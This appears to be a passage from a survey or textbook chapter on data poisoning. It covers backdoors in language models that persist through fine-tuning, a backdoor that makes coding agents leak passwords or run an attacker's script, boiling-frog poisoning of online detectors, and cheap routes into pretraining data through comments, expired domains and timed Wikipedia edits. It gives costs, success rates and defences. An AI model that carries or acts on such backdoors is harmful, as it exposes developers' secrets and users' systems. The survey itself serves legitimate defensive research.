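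Some of these results contradict the original. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors were more durable when the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in writing and the reasoning was then deleted. In the replication, those backdoors were less durable. Durability also seemed to depend on the algorithm used to update the parameters. The researchers don't claim the original results were wrong, but they predict that pirate training would have stopped the behaviour in the original models too.

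Zhan and colleagues tested a backdoor under conditions closer to commercial practice. They planted it in three coding models, so that a short comment in a program made the model send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. They then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might, first fine-tuning it on solved programming tasks and then using reinforcement learning. They tested both an ordinary backdoor, which worked every time before this training, and a version that the attacker had refined before release to make it last. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

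| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Refined backdoor, after fine-tuning | Refined, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of a point or two mean little. Fine-tuning caused most of the drop in the backdoor's effectiveness, and reinforcement learning had little further effect.

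The refinement exploits how training steps interact. Let L_b be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger works reliably. One small step of the developer's training changes it to approximately

L_b − η(g_b · g_c)

where η is the step size, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and g_c is the gradient of the developer's loss. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and the step weakens the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, the developer's own training strengthens it. The attacker therefore tries to start with a low L_b and bring the gradients into better agreement, and can do this without seeing the developer's data.

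The largest model is a less convincing threat than the table suggests, because planting the ordinary backdoor cut the model's success rate on a standard set of programming tasks from 33.7 to 6.7 per cent, which a buyer would probably notice. Other work also finds that a backdoor's durability depends on how the attacker made it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that simple backdoors fade over repeated updates, while a method designed for persistence preserved over 99 per cent of the effect. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which backdoors with short triggers nearly vanished after one round of renewed safety training, while those with long triggers lasted through several.

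Removing a backdoor is fairly easy for a defender who knows the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), 20 training steps were largely enough. Huang, Puri and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. Their defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor disappears too. The planting step alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. After the second step, the original attack worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. These results are encouraging, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether the method worked.

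### When the attack happened

Suppose a supplier plants Zhan and colleagues' backdoor in a model in January, a developer fine-tunes the model in March, and somebody posts a comment containing the trigger in a public code repository in June. In July, an agent built on the model reads the comment and sends out the developer's passwords, months after the developer's training and longer still after the supplier's tampering. The date of the attack depends on whether it means when the attacker acted, when the model changed, or when the harm occurred.

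When a disguised message fools a classifier that was trained once on honest data, the harm follows soon after the attacker's act, and the model never changes. A backdoor can cause harm long after the attacker plants it, and depending on the trigger, the attacker may not need to act again. If the trigger is the French language, an ordinary customer can set it off by asking an ordinary question in French. An investigator who looks only at the log from that day will find no attacker, and blocking the customer would leave the backdoor in place for the next person who writes in French.

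## Online learners, whose test inputs become training data

A backdoor can sit in a finished model for months before anyone triggers it. Some systems are never finished, because they keep learning from the inputs they judge. Barreno and colleagues called these online learning systems in 2006. In the strictest form, the system updates its parameters after every input:

w_(t+1) = U(w_t, z_t)

Here w_t stands for the parameters after t inputs, z_t is the next input, and U is the update rule. Many systems instead store their inputs for a day or a week, retrain on them, and use the resulting model until the next round. Either way, the current model makes a prediction for an input, and that input then helps train a later model.

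Operators accept this because normal behaviour changes. Network traffic depends on the time of day, for example, and a detector trained on last month's traffic may raise false alarms about this month's. But Barreno and colleagues warned that online learning "potentially simplifies causative attacks", and added that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. Operators expect an online learner to change, so a small change doesn't look suspicious.

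In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) wrote that an attack during deployment may be either causative or exploratory. Their attacker influences the detector only by sending it new inputs.

### The boiling frog attack

In a 2011 paper, Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a detector that watches traffic volumes on the 54 links of Abilene, a backbone network. The detector applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most, to unlabeled training data. Volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together, so a few directions account for most normal traffic. The detector flags any period in which too much of the traffic falls outside them.

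The attacker plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic and would normally stand out. The attacker first sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route to make volumes there vary more. PCA models normal traffic by how it varies, so large swings on that route become part of the normal pattern.

Before any poisoning, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of the denial-of-service attacks. In just one week, an attacker who could see only the traffic at the point where the chaff entered the network could raise the miss rate to 28 per cent by adding chaff that increased average link traffic by 10 per cent.

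A patient attacker can spread the work over many weeks. Huang and colleagues call this boiling frog poisoning, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. It goes like this:

1. In the first week, the attacker adds a little chaff.
2. At the end of the week, the operator removes everything that the current detector flagged and trains a new detector on the rest.
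3. The attacker multiplies the amount of chaff by a fixed factor. The new detector has already adapted to the old amount, so it accepts much of the larger one.
4. The attacker repeats this for as many weeks as necessary, then stops the chaff and launches the denial-of-service attack.

The researchers tried weekly growth factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15. After ten increases, the amount of chaff is about 10 per cent higher on the slowest schedule and four times as high on the fastest. Factors of 1.05 and 1.15 made the detector miss far more attacks within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect, but they were stealthier.

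Removing anomalies before each round of training is an unreliable precaution because the detector that flags them is the one under attack. Chaff has to get past this week's detector to train next week's, so each step of the attack needs both a successful evasion and a successful poisoning. The operator trained each new detector only on the latest week's data, but this didn't help because the previous detector had filtered that data.

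Huang and colleagues replaced the learning method with Antidote, which looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance, because a few extreme values barely change a median. They report that this greatly reduces the influence of outliers and lets the detector reject poisoned data.

### How much an attacker gains when the detector forgets

Barreno and colleagues worked out the attacker's effort for a much simpler detector. It computes the mean of its n training points, flags anything farther than R from that mean, and retrains on the points it accepts. To make it accept an intrusion at a distance of R + D from the mean, an attacker has to move the mean by D towards the intrusion.

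The attacker's best move is to place each point exactly R from the current mean, in the direction of the intrusion. The detector would reject a point farther out, and a nearer one would move the mean less. If the detector keeps every point, the k-th attack point brings the total to n + k and moves the mean by R/(n + k). After m attack points, the mean has moved by

R/(n + 1) + R/(n + 2) + … + R/(n + m) ≈ R ln(1 + m/n)

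Setting this equal to D and solving for m gives the number of points the attacker needs:

m ≈ n(e^(D/R) − 1)

The effort grows exponentially with the distance because each attack point adds to the data that the next one has to shift. This agrees with the bound Barreno and colleagues gave in 2006. Kloft and Laskov credit the analysis to Nelson and Joseph's 2006 work and prove the result again in a different way.

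Kloft and Laskov then asked what happens if the detector holds only n points at a time. In the simplest version, it makes room for a new point by removing one that sits at the current mean, so that the removal itself doesn't move anything. Each attack point now moves the mean by R/n, however many came before it, and the attacker needs

m = nD/R

The table compares the two detectors for n = 1,000.

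| Distance to move the mean | Attack points if the detector keeps everything | Attack points if it holds 1,000 points |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1R | 105 | 100 |
| 0.5R | 649 | 500 |
| R | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2R | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3R | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5R | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Other rules for discarding points don't protect the detector. Discarding a random point gives the same expected result. Discarding the oldest may be worse, because the oldest points tend to lie behind the moving mean, and removing them pushes it further forward. In simulations, the attack also progressed at a steady rate when the detector discarded the stored point nearest to the new one, a rule Kloft and Laskov had some hope for because it keeps the data varied. With many input features, the attack was faster against this rule than against the simplest version.

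But a detector that never forgets is slow to adapt when honest traffic changes. Suppose it has stored 20,000 points when the traffic changes permanently. If it accepts all the new traffic, then after 2,000 new points its mean has covered only one eleventh of the distance to the new centre. A detector that holds only the latest 1,000 points would have caught up completely after the first 1,000. The formula treats an attacker's points the same as honest ones, so whatever slows poisoning also slows adaptation, which was the reason for learning online. A larger window is a compromise, because doubling n doubles both the attacker's work and the time the detector needs to catch up.

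The exponential protection may also matter less than it seems. Kloft and Laskov tested the detector on real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit, and the exploits lay only 0.06R to 0.18R beyond the boundary. To move the boundary of a 1,000-point detector by 0.18R, an attacker would need about 180 points if the detector discards old points and about 197 if it keeps them. In their experiment with 250 training points and the nearest-point rule, an attacker in full control of the incoming data needed to send at most about 35 per cent as many points as the detector started with.

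### Why the number of retraining rounds matters

These formulas assume that the detector updates after every point. If it retrains once a week, all of a week's attack points have to lie within R of the same mean, so together they can't move it by more than R. Moving the mean by 3R therefore takes at least three rounds of retraining, and in practice more, because the mean still includes the older data.

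Barreno and colleagues worked out the best schedule for attacking a detector that starts with no data of its own. To move the mean by 3R in four rounds, the attacker adds 1, 2, 6 and 18 points, so that the total triples each round and reaches 27. Having more rounds reduces the number of points needed, and with ten rounds the lower bound on the total falls to about 10. The best plan starts small and grows by a constant factor, much like the boiling frog schedule.

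All of these points arrive while the detector is in use, and the number of updates between the first point and the intrusion limits the attacker.

### Honest traffic as a defence

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. That is rarely true of a busy website, and honest visitors make a large difference. Suppose a fraction ν of the new points comes from the attacker and the rest comes from visitors whose requests still centre on the original mean. Once the mean has moved by D, each attack point pushes it forward in proportion to R, and each honest point pulls it back, on average, in proportion to D. The mean stops moving when the two balance:

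νR = (1 − ν)D, so D = R · ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic can move the mean by at most about 0.05R, even with unlimited time. Moving it by 3R would take 75 per cent of the traffic. This guarantee is much stronger than the exponential one, and it holds for a detector that phases out old data.

However, it depends on honest points continuing to affect the mean. If the sphere moves far enough, the detector starts to reject honest requests. These no longer pull the mean back, so the attacker can move the sphere faster. Kloft and Laskov proposed monitoring false alarms. If the rate passes a limit, the operator restores a safe version of the detector and stops the updates for a while. In their tests, 0.5 per cent seemed a reasonable limit for a detector that normally flagged 0.1 per cent of honest requests.

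For the 20 kinds of exploit, they calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of all traffic. They simulated one of the harder cases, an exploit of a Microsoft web server with a predicted threshold of 15.2 per cent. The attack failed with 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 16.

Kloft and Laskov argue that such shares would be very expensive on a prominent site. They might cost almost nothing on a quiet one. If honest visitors send 1,000 requests a day, an attacker needs to send only about 180 to make up 15.2 per cent of the total. An attacker's share of the traffic also differs from their share of the stored data, and the operator can't know the traffic share without being able to tell who sent each request.

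### Choosing which examples to corrupt

A running mean is an unusually simple learner. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies attacks on classifiers that adjust their parameters slightly after each labelled example to reduce the loss on that example. The attacker knows all 400 examples in the stream in advance and can alter a limited number of them, keeping their values within a fixed range.

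The order of the examples matters a lot in online learning, because altering one example changes every later version of the classifier. In ordinary training, order often makes little difference. Wang and Chaudhuri compared two goals an attacker might have. In the semi-online setting, people use only the final classifier, so the attacker cares only about that one. In the fully online setting, people use every version, as with a tool that predicts share prices, so the attacker wants to do damage throughout.

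Attacks on the final classifier concentrated on the end of the stream when the learner's steps stayed the same size or shrank slowly, since later honest examples would have undone any earlier damage. They concentrated on the beginning when the steps shrank quickly, before the steps became too small to change the learner much. Attackers who used the order of the stream did better than those who ignored it. Learners whose steps shrank quickly were the most vulnerable, and the semi-online setting was easier to attack than the fully online one.

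This seems to conflict with the result for the moving mean, where a learner that becomes harder to move is safer. The difference is probably due to when the attack starts. The detector that never forgets had n clean points before the attack began, whereas Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker could corrupt the stream from its first example, when the steps were largest. Shrinking the steps protects whatever the system learned early, including any poison. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no single version of the classifier depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the classifiers from the second half of the stream, but they left testing this to later work.

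Few attackers know what data will arrive in the future, and *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops the assumption that they do. Its attacker sees each example as it arrives, may change it before the learner receives it, and can track the model's parameters. At each step, the attacker's objective penalizes both the size of the change to the example and the model's remaining distance from the one the attacker wants.

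An attacker who plans ahead does better than one who optimises only the current step. The planner uses past examples to predict the next ones, plans a series of changes, carries out only the first, and then plans again with the new information. Engineers use the same method, called model predictive control, to run chemical plants.

In a small test, honest data formed two clusters, centred on −1 and +1. The learner's estimates of the centres started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them to −3 and +3. Over 500 examples, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with the short-sighted attack. Planning ahead cut it to 1,265, compared with 1,256 for an attacker who knew all the future examples. Not knowing the future therefore hardly hindered the attacker here, but this attacker could change any example, which is much more power than a spammer has.

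The planning attacker made large changes at first to get the model near its target, then small ones to keep it there. Zhang and colleagues' learner trains on everything it receives, so the attacker gains by making large changes early. The boiling frog attack does the reverse and starts with small changes, because the detector it targets discards anomalies.

Both kinds of attacker watch the model and choose the next example based on what they see. Under the 2006 definition, watching is exploratory and sending the example is causative, but an online attacker alternates between the two at every step. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied four standard defences and identified conditions under which each allows or resists rapid poisoning. They found that the outcome against a weaker and more realistic attacker depends on how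 easy the original learning problem is.

### Models that adjust to each batch of inputs

Test-time adaptation brings training and use closer still. A developer trains a classifier in the usual way but lets it adjust to the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, for instance when a camera moves from clear weather to fog. Some methods update the classifier's parameters to make its predictions on the new inputs more confident. Others recompute the averages that the network uses to rescale its internal values.

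As an invented example of the second method, a classifier labels a number "high" if the number exceeds the average of its batch. Four people send in 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average is 5, so the person who sent 6 gets the answer "high". If an attacker sends 28 in place of the 8, the average becomes 10, and the person who sent 6 gets the answer "low", even though that person's input and the original training set haven't changed.

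*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) showed on real models that manipulating a small set of test inputs can change the predictions on other people's harmless inputs. With a fixed classifier, a manipulated input changes only its own prediction. The paper explores two partial remedies: starting from an adversarially trained model, and estimating the averages in a way that extreme inputs can't easily distort.

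Researchers have had to combine the old terms to describe such attacks. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) uses the name "test-time data poisoning", which would be a contradiction if poisoning could only happen before deployment. It also criticises earlier experiments for assuming that the attacker can read the model's current parameters, which is unrealistic when they change all the time. It argues that every query, including harmless ones, should count towards the attacker's budget. This makes sense for a model that learns from its inputs, because even a query meant only to probe the model may change it.

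*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) proposes an attack close to a backdoor. Earlier attacks on test-time adaptation either reduced overall accuracy or made the model misjudge a whole class, and an operator could notice either. The new attack is meant to make the model misclassify only inputs that carry a trigger, while its other predictions look normal. Unlike an ordinary backdoor attack, it operates "strictly at test time", so the attacker can plant and trigger the behaviour through test inputs, without access to the original training.

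How long the damage lasts depends on what the system keeps between batches. If it recomputes its averages for each batch and discards them afterward, the damage ends with that batch and the operator has nothing to repair. If it carries its updated parameters forward, later users may also get wrong answers, and the operator has to restore an earlier version.

### Learning or repeating

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a deployed system is learning. One example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it had posted racist and other offensive messages. People often cite Tay as a case of users poisoning a system that learned from them.

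The offensive posts alone don't show that the attack was causative. If a user tells a chatbot to repeat a sentence and it does, the same words appear in public whether or not any parameter has changed. If none has, the attack is an exploratory one on a badly designed feature, and switching the feature off would end it. For the attack to be causative, one group's messages would have to change what the bot said to other people who hadn't asked for offensive replies. Comparing the bot's stored state before and after those messages would help to show whether this happened, as would comparing its answers to the same harmless question from an unconnected account in the morning and in the evening.

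## Publishing web pages to influence pretraining

An online learner gets its data from its users, while a language model gets most of its pretraining data from people who may never use it or hear of it. In the early papers, an attacker had to get data to one particular learner. The spammer sent email to the organisation whose filter was the target, and the allergy attacker scanned a network that Autograph monitored. Someone who posts text on a public web page doesn't need to contact a target or even have one in mind, and several companies may train on the page, or none may.

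In the causative game, the attacker chooses A_train, the procedure that produces the training data. Anyone who can publish on the web now controls a very small part of that procedure, often for models that don't exist yet. How useful this is to an attacker depends on how likely a page is to reach the corpus and whether a few pages among billions can change a model's behavior.

### From a web page to a model's parameters

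First, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages by following links) has to collect the page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Site owners can block crawlers or ask them to stay away, and a crawler may never reach a given page. Software then extracts the readable text and discards menus and other clutter. Next, the developer applies filters, which typically include simple rules about length and repetition, a language check and a quality classifier. As with Olmo 3, removing duplicates and sampling unevenly can also drop or repeat a page before training starts.

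An attacker doesn't need their own website, because many sites let strangers post comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a comment would reach a training corpus. They examined 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release. In saved copies of the pages that had comments, they replaced the comments with their own texts, which averaged about 38 words. They then ran the copies through software used to prepare the Olmo 3 training data.

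| Step | Share that gets through (per cent) |
|---|---:|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8 |
| The page passes the language filters | 40.4 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1 |
| All steps together | 0.13 |

At this rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 comments, which a program could easily post automatically.

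The true number could be higher. All the pages in the sample were already in Common Crawl, so the estimate leaves out pages that no crawler collects. Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on real sites, where moderators or spam protection might have removed it. Another developer's filters might also be stricter.

The filters also do little to separate planted text from ordinary comments. Pages with their original comments passed the three filters 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for pages with planted comments. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a false claim under a good article is more likely to pass. Removing duplicate pages made no difference in this test, presumably because each comment was on a different page. If an attacker put the same page on a thousand websites, this step would probably remove most of the copies.

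Online advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they usually don't reach the corpus, because a script loads them after the page opens and Common Crawl saves the page as the server first sends it. Having a language model rewrite web text before training also removes some poison. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and strange repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the false claims kept their meaning. Poison that reads like ordinary opinion is therefore harder to remove this way.

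### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Whether a comment reaches a corpus depends largely on luck. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) presents two methods that are more dependable.

The first attack targets image datasets such as LAION-400M, which is a list of about 408 million image addresses with captions. Anyone who wants the dataset has to download each image from its original address. The captions can't change, but the owner of an address can replace the picture at any time, and when a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and those who later download the images see different pictures.

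About 0.7 per cent of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains. By first buying the domains with the lowest price per image, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. The list of images in COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of the domains had expired by the time it was released, so someone with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images that day.

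The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. Their server returned an error for every image, so they poisoned nobody's data, but they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches pictures with text. The model gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60 per cent of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

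The second method, frontrunning, works on text from Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a malicious edit that is in place when the snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot for good. English Wikipedia produces snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed. An attacker can therefore estimate when an article's turn will come:

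t ≈ T + (t′ − T′)

Here T is when the new snapshot starts, T′ is when the previous one started, and t′ is when the previous one reached the article. If the previous snapshot reached the article five hours after starting, the new one should also reach it after about five hours. Most of these estimates were accurate to within about half an hour.

About 32 per cent of corrections on Wikipedia take more than an hour, so an edit made shortly before the expected time of a snapshot has a reasonable chance of still being there when it is taken. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles. Across the other language editions they studied, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent. They made no edits, and they expect Wikipedia would block or slow down anyone who tried this on a large scale.

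It is less clear how much of a training corpus this would poison. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts Wikipedia at 4.3 per cent of the data for an earlier Olmo model, so an attacker could reach about 0.27 per cent of the whole. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the Olmo 3 data, and 6.5 per cent of that is about 0.004 per cent. The second figure counts documents instead of text and comes from a newer corpus, but the gap is so large that the 0.27 per cent estimate shouldn't be applied to other models without checking.

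### What the keepers of datasets changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers about the problem before publishing. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to check each image against its hash and discard those that don't match.

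Checking images against hashes of the original files stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no such hashes.

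For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 per cent.

Neither remedy helps much with the rest of the web. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, but a page that was malicious from the start will still match. Most web pages also have no editors checking for vandalism.

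### Poison that survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on more carefully chosen data might remove whatever a model learned from poisoned text in its pretraining corpus. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data to make it a chatbot.

The researchers tried four attacks, each on separate models. Three used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the text in its context, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favor one product over another or make false claims, such as that California is larger than Texas. The poisoned documents looked like chats. The attacker didn't know which format the finished chatbot would use, so the researchers wrote the documents in the formats of five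 other chatbots.

Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. The first attack made some models produce gibberish for nearly every prompt that contained the trigger. The larger models were more likely to repeat their context, which could contain a company's private instructions. The biased models still expressed false beliefs and preferences to anyone who asked about the subject.

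The attack on refusals failed. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to comply with harmful requests, though the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour, since they were trained on only about 5 per cent as much text as a full Olmo run at the time. The attack might therefore still work on a more capable model.

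They also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. It still clearly survived fine-tuning when 0.001 per cent of the tokens, or one in 100,000, were poisoned.

### Percentages and fixed numbers

Expressing the number of documents an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data can make an attack on a large model seem harder than it is. An attacker who needs 0.001 per cent of the documents needs 10,000 out of one billion, or 100,000 out of ten billion. Developers train larger models on more text, so the attacker would have to publish more pages to attack a larger model. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker can publish the same number of pages however large the corpus is, and a larger corpus offers more places to publish them.

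Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, compared these two possibilities. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, generally giving larger models more text. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

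The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly how surprising each token is, and counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, models of every size exceeded 200, but with 100 the attack didn't work. The effect of 250 documents was about the same for the largest and smallest models, even though they made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 per cent for the smallest.

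Two other experiments had similar results. In one, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chatbot to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

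A likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so training on more of it doesn't teach the model what should normally follow the trigger. For much the same reason, an attacker could easily shift SpamBayes's score for a rare word.

This may not be the whole explanation, because Graf and colleagues found something similar without a trigger. They trained models on short texts that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Ordinary web pages also discuss these companies. They measured how much more often each model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did. They reported the poison as a percentage, but readers can estimate the amounts because the models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter.

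| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

The larger model trained on nearly 11 times as much text, but the same amount of poison had roughly the same effect. The comparison can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of a larger model. Perhaps dilution weakens the poison, but larger models need fewer examples to learn from it. An attacker would benefit either way, as long as developers keep increasing model size and the amount of text together.

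Clean data can even help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments in fine-tuning a model to answer Michael in German but not do so on other prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model barely learned this from 100,000 poisoned examples alone, presumably because it had no examples showing when not to use German. It could learn the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Too much clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned examples, but 1,500 kept working with up to 400,000 clean ones. These results are from fine-tuning on a single behaviour, so they may not apply to pretraining.

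The near-constant number of poisoned documents doesn't contradict Kearns and Li, whose limit is a fraction of the training data, because the two attackers have different goals. Kearns and Li's attacker tries to stop a learner from reaching a given overall accuracy, and the limit depends on that accuracy. The attacker in Souly and colleagues' experiments adds a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish when it sees a secret trigger. This leaves almost all of the model's behaviour unchanged and adds practically nothing to the error rate on honest inputs.

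Souly and colleagues are cautious about their results, since they tested a narrow set of behaviours and more complex ones may need more documents. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper as showing that they would. Further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Their largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion, so applying the figure of 250 documents to current models is an extrapolation.

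### From gibberish to commands

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into finished agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

They compared two triggers. One was a string of ten rare characters, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path might appear on Anthropic's computers without the attacker's help, so this trigger, like the French-language one, makes the attack purely causative.

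With 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned, the file-path backdoor worked on 92.7 per cent of test prompts in the largest model and 13.1 per cent in the smallest. The rare-character backdoor worked on 10.5 and 2.1 per cent respectively. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any try produced a malicious command. This measure is reasonable for an agent that many people use many times, but the success rate per try is lower. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

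The backdoor's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. When they were sample conversations in which an assistant gave the malicious command, the file-path backdoor worked on only 3.2 per cent of prompts in the largest model. The 92.7 per cent figure came from documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns such a rule as knowledge and later uses it in formats it hasn't seen. These documents are also harder to filter because they read like technical documentation.

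Testing the model right after pretraining might have missed the backdoor, which rarely worked at that stage because the model hadn't learned the agent's format. After clean fine-tuning taught it the format, the model began to produce the malicious command.

The attack was much weaker with fewer documents. With 2,500, or 0.0005 per cent of the tokens, the rare characters worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single run of the largest model. A model that runs the attacker's script even that often is still a serious problem. But Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to produce gibberish reliably, so that figure doesn't apply to every behaviour.

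The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that attacks became stronger as model size increased. Graf and colleagues found that the bias towards a company mostly disappeared from larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, fine-tuning reduced the effect from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points in their 65-million-parameter model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in their 1.3-billion-parameter model. However, Zhang and colleagues found that similar biases persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The three groups used different poison and fine-tuning data, so model size may not be the main cause of the disagreement.

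### Attacking a model that doesn't exist yet

An attacker who publishes poisoned pages gets no immediate feedback. Lowd and Meek's spammer could send a filter thousands of test messages and adjust each one, but nobody can query a model that hasn't been trained. Months may pass before the developer releases it. If the attack fails, the attacker may not know whether a filter removed the pages, the model didn't learn from them, or fine-tuning undid the effect. The attacker then has to wait for another model before trying again.

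However, an attacker can test an attack before posting anything. Some developers publish their training data and filtering software, so the attacker can run a draft page through the same filters. The attacker can also pretrain a small model on poisoned data. If the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depends on model size, as Souly and colleagues found, this test gives some idea of what would work on a large model.

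An attacker can also work around what they don't know. The documents that stated a rule as a fact worked without imitating the finished agent's chat format, so the attacker didn't need to know that format. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the command fetched a script from a fixed address, and the attacker could rewrite that script at any time. The attacker therefore has to prepare the poison before training, but can wait until the model is in use to decide what the poison does.

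The delay makes pretraining a poor way to influence next month's election, but it can still work for promoting a product that will be on sale for years. The delay also gives a website's moderators time to remove a comment, but if a crawler has already copied the page, the comment stays in the archive.

The attacker can't test the model until it is released. Trying the trigger on a chatbot to see whether the attack worked is a form of probing, so it is exploratory under the 2006 definition. A developer might learn something from the strange string in the attacker's query, but would have to find it among everyone else's queries.

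### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched two of the image datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. The only match belonged to a company that buys up domain names, and it showed advertisements. They checked only two datasets for one method of attack, so the result provides little evidence about poisoned text elsewhere on the web.

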